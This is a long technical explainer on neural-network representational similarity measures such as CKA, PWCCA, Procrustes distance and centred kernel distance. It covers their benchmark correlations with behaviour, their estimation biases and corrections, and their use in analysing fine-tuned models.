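This is the order that the weights predict. By the time CKA detected the damage, only about 23 of the layer's 768 components remained and the probe had lost more than half its advantage over guessing. PWCCA was the most sensitive even though its threshold was high, since changing the random seed alone produced large PWCCA distances.

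### Correlation with behaviour

These two tests rest on intuitions about which changes matter. Ding and colleagues used measured behaviour instead. From a set of representations, they took the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference. For every other representation, they recorded its distance from the reference and the gap in accuracy, then calculated the rank correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means that ranking the representations by distance gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy gap, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

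The reference has to be an accurate model because two inaccurate models may have the same accuracy but make entirely different mistakes. A large distance between them would then be correct but would lower the correlation.

The table gives Spearman rank correlations, averaged over layers when the researchers tested each layer separately. The last three rows are for ResNet-14, an image classifier. Ding and colleagues could not calculate PWCCA for this network because its layers had more neurons than there were inputs.

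| What differed between the networks | Behaviour measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer | Probe: film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe: film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading word overlap (HANS) | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
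| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Stress test: antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Stress test: numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Seed and layer (images) | Probe: 100 image categories | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Seed and layer (images) | Probe: house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| Seed (images) | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

CKA came first when the networks differed in layer, which affects probe accuracy much more than the seed does. PWCCA narrowly came first when the damage began with the weakest components. Procrustes distance came first in only one of the six language tests and second in the other five. Ding and colleagues suggest that CCA gives too much weight to noise in unimportant components, while CKA depends so heavily on the largest components that it misses meaningful differences in the rest.

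The HANS result complicates the earlier specificity test. HANS contains sentence pairs in which shared words suggest the wrong answer. For example, "the lawyer thanked the doctor" does not imply that the doctor thanked the lawyer. The 100 models came from the same pretrained BERT and did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures partly tracked this difference, even when computed only on ordinary sentences. Some of the variation between seeds that had looked like noise therefore affected behaviour, and a measure that ignored all of it would have missed the difference in HANS accuracy.

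The choice of layer mattered as much as the choice of measure. At layer 7, the three measures were nearly equal, with correlations of 0.65 for Procrustes distance and PWCCA and 0.66 for CKA. At the last layer, the correlations were 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.47 for Procrustes distance and 0.19 for CKA.

No measure did well on the stress tests, which use similar questions about sentences that depend on opposites or numbers. These tests used 100 smaller BERT models, one for each combination of ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds. Ding and colleagues think the accuracies may have varied too little, or that two sources of randomness may be harder to account for than one. On corrupted images, the correlations for the 19 types of corruption ranged from −0.23 to 0.17, so a larger distance sometimes went with a slightly smaller gap in accuracy.

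### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven data sets of text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests compare similarity scores with behaviour, using models that differ only in their training seed. The other four use models or layers whose relationship the researchers control. For instance, they trained some models on images or sentences that contained a planted clue to the label, then checked whether models that relied on the clue to the same degree had more similar representations.

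On average over the tests, linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes distance ranked in the top half in all three areas. The best measure for images was Jaccard similarity, which few researchers had used. It lists each input's ten nearest neighbours in each network, then divides the number of neighbours that appear in both lists by the number of different neighbours across the two lists. If the lists share five neighbours, the score for that input is 5/15, or 0.33.

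The next table gives the results for BERT models trained on the film reviews. Higher is better in every row, and 1 is a perfect score.

| Test | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with difference in accuracy | −0.14 | −0.06 | −0.33 | 0.17 |
| Correlation with difference in outputs | 0.40 | 0.48 | −0.32 | 0.54 |
| Separating models by share of random labels | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
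| Separating models by reliance on planted clues | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Separating models by amount of altered training text | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Ranking layers by distance | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Even here, where CKA had the best overall record, Jaccard similarity beat it in three of the six tests. None of the four measures reliably detected the planted clues in BERT, but all four scored at least 0.99 on them in ResNet-18, an image network.

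PWCCA's negative correlations seem to contradict its good result on HANS, but they are probably due to the small number of inputs. The review data set has only 872 validation sentences, and these BERT models have 768 neurons per layer, so even two unrelated layers would have a mean squared canonical correlation of about 0.88. This makes it hard for PWCCA to distinguish one pair of models from another. The models also came from separately pretrained versions of BERT, whereas those in the HANS test all came from the same pretrained version.

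Preparing the data differently can matter as much as choosing another measure. ReSi includes a second version of Procrustes distance that skips the scaling to norm 1. On the random-label test in the table, this version scored 0.86 instead of 0.49, which suggests that the overall size of the activations carried information about how much the models had memorised. On altered training text, it scored worse, 0.43 instead of 0.52.

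*From Layers to Networks* (2026) uses ReSi to assess a new measure based on diffusion geometry, as Islam and colleagues did with MKA. But the benchmark's results for language have a narrow basis. The largest language model was SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, and all the models were fine-tuned classifiers rather than systems that write text. Apart from the layer-ranking test, ReSi compares only the last hidden layer, because the outputs come directly from it. In the HANS test, the choice of measure made the most difference at that layer.

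### Larger language models

More recent work on language models measures agreement in several ways but doesn't repeat the full comparison of the measures. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Their main measure ranks the distances between sentences within each model, then correlates the ranks between two models. The correlation was about 0.53 for all pairs of sentences from web text, but about 0.10 for pairs in which one sentence was among the 0.5% of the sample nearest to the other.

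Wu and Khosla also grouped sentences by a shared property and checked their distance-rank results with Procrustes alignment and linear prediction. All three methods showed the least agreement between the models on sentences with the same syntactic form. On sentences from the same discourse context, distance ranks showed almost as much agreement as on a varied sample (0.46 against 0.48), but the other two methods showed much less. Wu and Khosla didn't test which of these results better predicts what the models do.

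*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compares CKA between language models with how the models act when they interact. The trends were consistent across four variants of CKA and two ways of combining scores from different layers, so they are less likely to depend on one version of the formula. But the variants may share CKA's insensitivity to weak directions, so the result doesn't show whether CCA or Procrustes distance would give the same trends.

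### Which behaviour should count?

Which measure best tracks behaviour may depend partly on how behaviour is defined. The BERT results in ReSi support this. For the same models, CKA had a correlation of 0.48 with differences in outputs and −0.06 with differences in accuracy. Both are reasonable definitions of behaviour, but they can disagree because two models can make the same number of mistakes on different sentences.

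Ding and colleagues accept that no single test is enough to judge a distance measure. They expect its correlation with behaviour on any one task to be well below 1, because a distance has to reflect every important difference between two networks, while a task measures only one. They consider a measure good if its correlation is consistently high across many behaviours, and they call for a much wider range of tests than their own.

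This reply helps, but somebody still has to choose which tests to include and how many times to count each one. In the six language tests, the average correlations were 0.58 for Procrustes distance, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. Counting the deletion test twice would put PWCCA ahead of CKA. Procrustes distance would stay first, so its lead depends somewhat less on the choice of tests.

Klabunde and colleagues recommend choosing a measure based on the behaviour of interest. For differences in outputs, their results favour Jaccard similarity for images and distance correlation for language. Distance correlation is related to CKA but uses distances between inputs instead of dot products.

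If behaviour is the standard, researchers could compare two networks directly by their performance on a set of tasks, but Ding and colleagues argue that a small set may miss differences that nobody thought to test. The models in the HANS experiment performed similarly on ordinary test sentences, and only the unusual sentences showed how differently they generalised. A large distance between representations can be a reason to look for such differences, although it would have given very little warning on the stress tests.

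## How much does a score depend on the inputs and neurons sampled?

Ordinary CKA can be close to 1 for two unrelated networks if researchers use too few inputs, and corrected CKA can be far too low if they record too few neurons. Both are estimation errors, and better estimators reduce them. The score also depends on which inputs the researchers choose, and collecting more inputs of the same kind doesn't change that.

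### Too few inputs push ordinary CKA towards 1

Suppose two layers with $p_1$ and $p_2$ neurons receive the same $n$ probe inputs, and all their activations are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each diagonal entry of a layer's Gram matrix is the dot product of an input's activation vector with itself. This is a sum of squares, so it is about $p_1$ in one layer and $p_2$ in the other. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of positive and negative products that mostly cancel, so its typical size is only $\sqrt{p_1}$ or $\sqrt{p_2}$.

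When CKA multiplies the matching entries of the two matrices, the off-diagonal products cancel on average, but the diagonal ones are all positive and add up to about $np_1p_2$. Two layers that have nothing in common therefore still get a positive score. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* gives an approximation for random data, which simplifies to

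$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{n+1}{p_1}\right)\left(1+\frac{n+1}{p_2}\right)}}.$$

For two unrelated layers with 4,096 neurons each, the formula gives these scores:

| Probe inputs | Expected CKA |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 |

The paper also includes a simulation with 1,024 inputs, which compares a random matrix of 1,024 columns with another of between 10 and 250,000 columns. By the formula, the score should rise from 0.07 when the second matrix has 10 columns to 0.50 when it has 1,024, and then level off at 0.71. It would approach 1 only if both matrices became much wider. Debiased CKA, a corrected version of the score, stayed near 0 throughout.

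Trained layers usually have a smaller bias than their width suggests, because a few directions hold much of the variance. The participation ratio measures how many directions share it:

$$\gamma=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the separate directions. It equals the number of neurons if all the variances are equal, and 1 if one direction holds everything. With unequal variances, the argument about diagonal entries gives the same formula with $\gamma$ in place of $p$. Two unrelated layers with a participation ratio of 50 would score only about 0.05 on 1,000 inputs, even if each had 4,096 neurons.

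The bias can still change a study's conclusions. The same paper compared two image networks with brain recordings from people viewing the same pictures. Ordinary CKA was high even when random numbers replaced the brain data. With magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields, ordinary CKA was the same whether the recordings were matched to the right pictures or shuffled. Debiased CKA was about 0 for random and shuffled data. For correctly matched data, it was slightly positive with functional MRI and about 0 with MEG.

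### The debiased estimator, and why a score can be negative

The correction leaves out every comparison of an input with itself. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give the standard formula, which Song and colleagues derived. If $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the uncentred Gram matrices with their diagonals set to 0, then

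$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right].$$

The first term sums the products of matching entries, and the other two do the centring, again without using any input twice. Debiased CKA divides this value by the square root of the product of the two layers' own $\mathrm{HSIC}_u$ values, as before.

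In the four-input example, where ordinary linear CKA was 0.47, the off-diagonal products add up to 28. Every row of $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ adds up to −5, so each matrix has a total of −20 and $\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1$ is 100. The calculation is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L)=\tfrac14\left[28+\tfrac{400}{6}-100\right]\approx-1.3,\qquad
\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,K)=\tfrac14\left[172+\tfrac{400}{6}-100\right]\approx34.7.$$

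The value for $L$ with itself is also 34.7, so debiased CKA is −1.3/34.7, or about −0.04. If these four inputs are the only ones of interest, 0.47 is the exact score. If they are a sample from a larger set, they give no evidence of similarity across that set, though four is far too few for a reliable estimate.

Without the diagonal, the numerator of linear CKA is no longer a sum of squares, so debiased CKA can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. It averages 0 for unrelated layers, so some of their scores must fall below 0. A small negative score means the similarity is indistinguishable from chance, not that the networks arrange the inputs in opposite ways.

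Some bias remains because the correction applies to each HSIC value and not to their ratio. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator. Chun and colleagues show that averaging the HSIC estimates from several independent samples before taking the ratio reduces the remaining bias in proportion to the number of samples.

Researchers can check for this problem by recomputing the score on random subsets of different sizes. If the ordinary score keeps falling as the subsets grow, there are too few inputs. The spread of the debiased score across subsets of the same size shows how uncertain the score is at that size. Bootstrapping, which draws inputs at random with replacement, can give an interval for the full set, but it often draws the same input twice. These duplicates bring back the self-comparisons that the correction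 removed, so the average of the bootstrap scores is not a good estimate of the similarity.

### Recording only some of the neurons

Debiased CKA treats the recorded neurons as the whole layer. In brain research they are usually a small sample, and a researcher might also keep only some of a large network's neurons to save memory. Chun and colleagues show that debiased CKA is then too low on average. If the researcher samples $q_a$ neurons from one layer and $q_b$ from the other, independently, the expected score is approximately

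$$\text{true CKA}\times\sqrt{\frac{q_a}{q_a+\gamma_a-1}\cdot\frac{q_b}{q_b+\gamma_b-1}},$$

where $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$ are the participation ratios of the complete layers. The error comes from the denominator of CKA, which compares each layer with itself and so multiplies each sampled neuron by itself. The numerator compares two separate samples of neurons, so it has no such terms.

In one of their simulations, both layers spread their variance evenly over 300 directions and the true CKA was 1. With 200 neurons from each layer, the formula predicts a score of 0.40, and adding inputs doesn't raise it. With 3,000 neurons, it predicts 0.91.

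Chun and colleagues correct the denominator by leaving out these products too. Xiong and colleagues write the correction for a layer with sampled neurons $\mathbf x_1,\dots,\mathbf x_q$ as

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_c(X,X)=\frac{1}{q(q-1)}\sum_{a\ne b}\mathrm{HSIC}_u\!\left(\mathbf x_a\mathbf x_a^{\mathsf T},\,\mathbf x_b\mathbf x_b^{\mathsf T}\right).$$

Here each term compares the Gram matrices of two different neurons. In the simulation, the corrected score recovered the true value even with small samples of neurons. However, the bias formula assumes that the two samples are independent. It doesn't apply directly if a researcher keeps the same 200 neurons from a base model and its fine-tuned version, because those neurons correspond to one another.

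*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) attributes the same underestimate to changes in the directions of the activations. With few neurons, the strongest directions in the sample still resemble those of the full layer. Below a certain strength, a direction in the sample becomes a mixture of many of the full layer's directions, and its overlap with the matching direction in another network almost disappears. This lowers both CKA and the version of CCA tested in the paper, which uses the ten strongest directions of each layer. Sampling too few inputs has the opposite effect on CCA, making it too high.

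Their correction first estimates how quickly the variances decline from one direction to the next, assuming a power law. It then calculates how much a sample of that size would blur the directions, and searches for the true overlaps that would produce the observed ones. This can recover only the strongest directions, since the sample holds too little information about the rest. It also relies on the power-law assumption, which Chun and colleagues' estimator doesn't need.

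Neither correction is necessary when researchers have recorded every neuron in both layers and want to compare only those layers. If they recorded only some of the neurons, they can repeat the comparison with twice as many and see whether the debiased score rises.

### Error bounds for centred kernel distance

Xiong and colleagues avoid the problem of estimating a ratio by using a distance instead. They divide each Gram matrix by its number of neurons and define the squared centred kernel distance (CKD) as

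$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=h_{KK}+h_{LL}-2h_{KL},$$

where $h$ is again the HSIC of two Gram matrices. This is the squared straight-line distance between the two centred Gram matrices, apart from a constant factor. It has an unbiased estimator, which combines the neuron-corrected values for $h_{KK}$ and $h_{LL}$ with the input-corrected value for $h_{KL}$.

They also prove a limit on the variance of this estimator. For $n$ inputs and $q_a$ and $q_b$ sampled neurons,

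$$\mathrm{Var}\le C\left(\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2\right),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac1n+\frac1{q_a}+\frac1{q_b}.$$

The number of dimensions in the input doesn't appear in $\varepsilon$, so the error shrinks at the same rate for photographs as for simple inputs. The constant $C$ depends on how extreme the activations can be.

Under the formula, adding only inputs eventually stops helping. With 10,000 inputs and 100 neurons from each network, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0201. Increasing the inputs to 100,000 barely changes it, but doubling the neurons from each network halves it. Xiong and colleagues therefore advise keeping the numbers of inputs and neurons similar if both are about equally hard to collect. Their results for image networks and for the visual cortex of two monkeys followed the predicted pattern.

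The bound gives a rate of improvement, but it can't be used directly as a margin of error because the proof leaves part of $C$ unspecified. For an actual comparison, Xiong and colleagues recommend resampling inputs and neurons together. Resampling becomes unreliable when the distance is close to 0, so they suggest a permutation test in that case.

Unlike CKA, CKD depends on the overall size of the activations. In the four-input example, the squared distance without bias correction is 4.5. Doubling every activation in $X$ raises it to 56.25, while CKA stays at 0.47. Xiong and colleagues claim only that CKD's errors are easier to analyse than CKA's, not that CKD is a better measure.

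### Noise in the training data

Sampling more inputs can't remove a difference that comes from training. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) trained identical networks on separate data sets from the same source. In the simplest case, the target was a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was the variance of the weights in that sum divided by the variance of the noise.

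For networks with two layers of weights and no $\max$ step, the paper derives the correlation $r$ between what two such networks learn. If $\alpha$ is the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, then

$$r=\frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}\ \text{ for }\alpha>1,\qquad
r=\frac{\alpha\,\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\ \text{ for }\alpha<1.$$

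With an SNR of 5, the correlation is 0.36 when there are half as many examples as dimensions, 0 when there are equally many, and 0.83 when there are twice as many examples as dimensions. When the numbers are equal, the network has only just enough freedom to fit every example exactly, so it also fits the noise, which differs between the two data sets.

The same pattern appeared in networks with ReLU neurons and in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with some labels randomised. More noise made the networks less alike, and similarity was lowest near the point where they could only just fit the training data. However, similarity didn't fall to 0 in these networks.

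The paper scores similarity by how well an input's nearest neighbour in one network predicts which inputs are close to it in the other, so these results are only indirect evidence about CKA. The noise is in the training data, not in the measurement of activations, so a low score between two networks trained on noisy data may be correct. Comparing several pairs of networks trained on separate samples would show how much difference the noise alone produces.

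### Which inputs to use

Even a precise score describes only one set of inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* tested whether scores carry over from one set of images to another. It calculated linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of 64 vision models on each of 23 data sets, then correlated these scores between every two data sets.

The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so a pair of models that was more similar than most on one data set was usually more similar than most on another. The scores themselves could still differ between data sets, since halving every score on one of them would not change the correlation. Scores varied most for pairs with middling averages.

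Scores on photographs of aircraft and two sets of medical images agreed least with scores on the other data sets. Scores were most consistent for self-supervised models, which are trained without labels, and least consistent for comparisons between label-trained models and models trained on images with captions. Architecture mattered little. But the study can't fully separate the effects of training method and training data, because the two often went together. For instance, only models trained on captions had used the largest data sets.

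The relation between similarity and accuracy also depended on the images. On data sets about a single subject, such as flowers, similar models tended to have similar accuracy. On ImageNet-1k the relation was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had low CKA scores. A claim that two models are similar therefore needs scores from several data sets, reported separately, including one that resembles the inputs the models will receive in use.

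### Similarity already present in the inputs

Two photographs with nearly identical pixels will probably have similar activations in the first layers of almost any network. This alone can give two networks a high CKA score. Cui, Kumar and colleagues, in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, presented in 2022, call the similarity among the raw inputs a confounder and remove it by regression. If $K_0$ is the Gram matrix of the raw inputs, they replace each layer's Gram matrix $K$ with

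$$K-\hat\alpha K_0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_{i,j}(K_0)_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(K_0)_{ij}^2}.$$

The coefficient $\hat\alpha$ makes the remainder as small as possible. The remainder can have negative eigenvalues, which a kernel matrix can't have, so the method sets these to 0 and rescales the result before calculating CKA.

For example, suppose that two layers' centred Gram matrices are each the sum of $K_0$ and a part specific to that layer. If the specific parts each have a third of the norm of $K_0$ and are perpendicular to $K_0$ and to each other, CKA between the layers is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, even though everything the layers have in common was already in the inputs. Subtracting $K_0$ from both matrices reduces the score to 0.

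Cui and colleagues scrambled two image networks by adding random noise to every weight, then compared their first layers. Ordinary CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and its fine-tuned version. After the correction, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned pair 0.72. They used only 20 images and the ordinary HSIC estimator, so finite-sample bias may also have raised the scores.

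They also tested whether the score between two trained networks was clearly higher than the scores between random networks. On average across the blocks of layers, 24% of the trained pairs passed this test with ordinary CKA and 50% passed with corrected CKA. The correction helped most in the third and fourth blocks, where none of the trained pairs passed with ordinary CKA and all of them passed with corrected CKA. In the deeper blocks, no pairs passed with either version.

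The correction helped most when each comparison used different inputs. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and expected it to change less when the new data resembled English, which made up the largest share of its original training data. The rank correlation between CKA and the similarity of the data was −0.23 before the correction and 0.72 after it. For four styles of image, the correlation rose only from 0.68 to 0.75. When they used CKA to predict differences in accuracy on corrupted images, it barely rose, from 0.139 to 0.145.

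Whether to remove input similarity depends on the question. If two networks both preserve the arrangement of the pixels, they represent those inputs alike, and the ordinary score correctly reflects this. The corrected score is more relevant to what the networks add to the inputs. Cui and colleagues accept that ordinary CKA is meaningful when all comparisons use data from one source, and that input similarity can be worth keeping in some neuroscience studies. Their regression assumes that input similarity is added to the rest of the similarity, which may not hold in deep layers. Calculating CKA between each layer and the raw inputs is a quick way to check whether input similarity is an issue.

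### Moving some of the inputs

The earlier experiments by Davari and colleagues, in which CKA collapsed after they shifted one category of images, follow from a theorem about linear CKA. Take a centred representation and leave a subset $S$ of its inputs in place, making up a share $s\le\tfrac12$ of the total. Move all the others by the same distance $c$ in the same direction. As $c$ grows, CKA between the original and the altered representation approaches

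$$\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of }S\|^2}{\text{mean of }\|\mathbf x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the participation ratio of the original. The direction of the move doesn't appear in the formula.

In the rectangle $X$ from the four-input example, the mean squared length is 5 and $\sqrt\gamma$ is 1.21. The limit depends on which two inputs stay in place:

| Inputs left in place | Their mean | CKA in the limit |
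|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (same short side) | (2, 0) | 0.97 |
| 1 and 3 (same long side) | (0, 1) | 0.24 |
| 1 and 4 (opposite corners) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The move creates a new direction that separates the moved inputs from the rest. Once this direction accounts for nearly all the variance, CKA measures only how well that split matches the original arrangement. If inputs 1 and 2 stay in place, the split follows the strongest direction of the rectangle, so the score remains high.

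The theorem doesn't cover RBF CKA, so Davari and colleagues tested it by simulation. They placed 10,000 random points in each of two 1,000-dimensional cubes and moved one cube away from the other. Linear CKA and RBF CKA with wider bandwidths quickly fell below 0.2. With a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, RBF CKA didn't change. At such a narrow bandwidth, each of these points is similar only to itself, so the unchanged score isn't a sign of robustness.

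Davari and colleagues could also manipulate RBF CKA, as they had linear CKA. With the bandwidth at 0.8 times the median distance, they retrained a network to raise the scores between all its layers, and its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.4%. Retraining to lower all the scores reduced accuracy to 84.3%, a somewhat larger loss than with linear CKA. In a network retrained to raise its linear scores, many inputs from one category had moved far from the rest. This is the kind of change the theorem describes, although the network had not been explicitly trained to make it.

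*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* trained networks to solve a task differently from an earlier network by penalising similarity between the two. With CKA as the penalty, a new network could have used a similar shortcut, keeping the old solution and lowering the similarity score by adding irrelevant activity. The researchers instead penalised how well the new network's activations could predict the old network's, because adding activity doesn't make that prediction worse.

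A low CKA score may come from one category of inputs that the networks place differently. To check, researchers can recompute CKA within each category or leave out one category at a time. If the score rises sharply when one category is left out, the networks differ mainly in where they place that category.

### A few dominant inputs

A few extreme inputs can also make unrelated layers look alike. Researchers often display the CKA scores between all pairs of layers as a map, with one row and one column per layer. In very wide or deep networks, these maps often contain a large block of high scores, which suggests that many later layers have nearly the same representation. Davari and colleagues report that Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith traced these blocks to a few dominant inputs with shared characteristics.

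One distant input had this effect in the earlier example with five inputs. The spectral form of linear CKA shows how extreme an input must be to dominate a much larger sample. Suppose that two layers each have 1,000 probe inputs, and that 999 of them have activations of length 1, spread evenly over 100 directions. Each direction then has an eigenvalue of about 10, and the squared eigenvalues add up to about 10,000. Let the two layers have none of these directions in common. Now give the remaining input an activation of length $R$ in both layers, along a direction of its own. This adds a shared direction with an eigenvalue of about $R^2$, so

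$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{R^4}{R^4+10{,}000}.$$

CKA is 0.50 if the input's activation is ten times as long as the others and 0.94 if it is twenty times as long, although the layers disagree completely about the other 999 inputs. Debiasing doesn't solve this, because the dominant input is part of the sample. In a language model, where each probe input may be a single token, one token with extremely large activations would have the same effect.

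Davari and colleagues also showed that a network can lose its block of high scores with little change in accuracy. They retrained image networks two, four and five times the standard width to have the same CKA map as the standard network. The blocks disappeared, and accuracy changed from 93.9% to 93.3%, from 93.7% to 94.1%, and from 93.7% to 93.2%.

Researchers can look for dominant inputs by listing the length of each input's centred activation, removing the few longest and recalculating the map. If a block disappears after five inputs out of 10,000 are removed, the high scores depended on those five inputs. Researchers can also scale every input's activation to the same length, but this discards any real information in the lengths.

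## What does it mean when weights and activations disagree about a fine-tuned model?

A weight distance counts every weight in a layer equally, whereas the activations depend mostly on the weights that the inputs use. Fine-tuning can therefore change the weights a lot and the activations very little, or the reverse. CKA can add to the disagreement because it ignores some large changes in activations.

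### From a weight change to an activation change

Take one linear layer that turns an input vector $\mathbf x$ into $W\mathbf x$. If fine-tuning replaces $W$ with $W+D$, the activations change by $D\mathbf x$. The squared length of this change is $\mathbf x^{\mathsf T}D^{\mathsf T}D\mathbf x$, which equals $\mathrm{tr}(D\mathbf x\mathbf x^{\mathsf T}D^{\mathsf T})$. Averaging over the inputs gives

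$$\mathbb E\,\|D\mathbf x\|^2=\mathrm{tr}(DSD^{\mathsf T}),\qquad S=\mathbb E[\mathbf x\mathbf x^{\mathsf T}].$$

$S$ is the second-moment matrix of the layer's inputs. Each diagonal entry is the average square of one component of $\mathbf x$, and each off-diagonal entry is the average product of two different components.

Suppose $\mathbf x$ has two uncorrelated components with mean zero and $S=\mathrm{diag}(100,\,0.01)$. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so neuron 1 copies $x_1$ and neuron 2 copies $x_2$. The table compares four weight changes of equal size.

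| Change | $\lVert D\rVert_F$ | Average squared change in activations | Linear CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double neuron 1's weight | 1 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Set neuron 1's weight to 0 | 1 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Double neuron 2's weight | 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Set neuron 2's weight to 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The average squared change is 10,000 times as large for neuron 1 as for neuron 2. However, CKA does not depend on this quantity alone. Doubling neuron 1 and switching it off both give an average squared change of 100, but doubling leaves CKA at 1 because it only strengthens a direction that already held nearly all the variance.

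Researchers can use the formula without calculating $S$ by recording the layer's inputs in the base model, multiplying them by $D$, and averaging the squared lengths of the results. They can compare this figure with the average for a random change of the same norm, $\|D\|_F^2\,\mathrm{tr}(S)/p$, where $p$ is the number of components in $\mathbf x$. In the example, that average is about 50. If a ReLU follows the layer, the formula gives an upper limit on the average squared change in the ReLU's output, because a ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers.

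$S$ also includes the average input, which centring removes. If $x_1$ were 10 on every input, doubling neuron 1's weight would change the activations by 100 on this measure, but the change would be the same for every input and so would not affect CKA. Replacing $S$ with the covariance matrix of the inputs excludes such constant shifts.

The result also depends on the probe inputs. Suppose a backdoor trigger sets $x_2$ to 10. If neuron 2's weight doubles, the squared change in activations is 100 on triggered prompts but averages 0.01 on ordinary ones.

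### Changes inherited from earlier layers

A layer's activations can change even if its own weights don't. For two linear layers with weight changes $D_1$ and $D_2$, the change after the second layer is

$$(W_2+D_2)(W_1+D_1)\mathbf x-W_2W_1\mathbf x=W_2D_1\mathbf x+D_2(W_1+D_1)\mathbf x.$$

The term $W_2D_1\mathbf x$ is inherited from the earlier layer and remains when $D_2$ is 0. Researchers can measure it by feeding the fine-tuned model's activations from the earlier layer into the base model's version of the later layer, then subtracting the base model's own activations at that later layer. The rest of the change in activations comes from the change in the later layer's own weights. In a Transformer, the residual stream also carries an early change to every later layer, unless some layer cancels it.

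An experiment in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) suggests that inherited changes can be substantial. Billa continued training BERT-base to fill in hidden words, but froze the lower half of its layers. At three depths within the frozen half, the Procrustes distance between the old and new representations (the mismatch left after the best rotation) was 0.058, 0.082 and 0.090. When every layer trained at the same learning rate, the distances were 0.088, 0.121 and 0.135. The representations in the frozen layers changed about two thirds as much as they did when those layers were trained, presumably because the word embeddings below them could still change.

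### The four combinations

Whether a change counts as small or large depends on a baseline, such as the difference between two models fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds.

When the weights and the representations both change little, fine-tuning may have had little effect. It may also have added a behaviour that the probe inputs don't trigger, which you can test by running both models on inputs like the fine-tuning data. Or the new behaviour may use directions too weak to affect a similarity score. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's tests for this, since small differences can still be readable.

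A small weight change with a large representation change has three likely explanations. The weight change may follow directions in which the inputs are strong, which is the case if $\mathrm{tr}(DSD^{\mathsf T})$ is far above its value for a random change of the same norm. The layer may also have inherited the change from earlier layers, and feeding the fine-tuned activations into the base layer measures how much it inherited. Finally, a few extreme inputs may dominate the score, which can be tested by removing the inputs with the longest activations.

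If the weights change a lot but the representations seem not to, $\mathrm{tr}(DSD^{\mathsf T})$ is again the first thing to check. A small value means that the weights changed mostly in directions the probe inputs don't use. A large value means that the activations changed in a way the similarity measure doesn't detect, unless an inherited change cancelled the effect of the layer's own weights, which the layer swap would reveal. The activations may have rotated or changed scale, the neurons may have swapped places, or the change may be in weaker directions, where CKA is less sensitive. Procrustes distance is near 0 after a rotation, reordering or uniform rescaling, but not after a substantial rearrangement of the weaker directions.

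Large changes in both weights and activations usually mean that fine-tuning reorganised the layer. Subtracting the wrong base model would produce the same result, so the weight cosine is worth checking first. Unstable training is another possible cause, and repeating the fine-tuning with other seeds tests for it.

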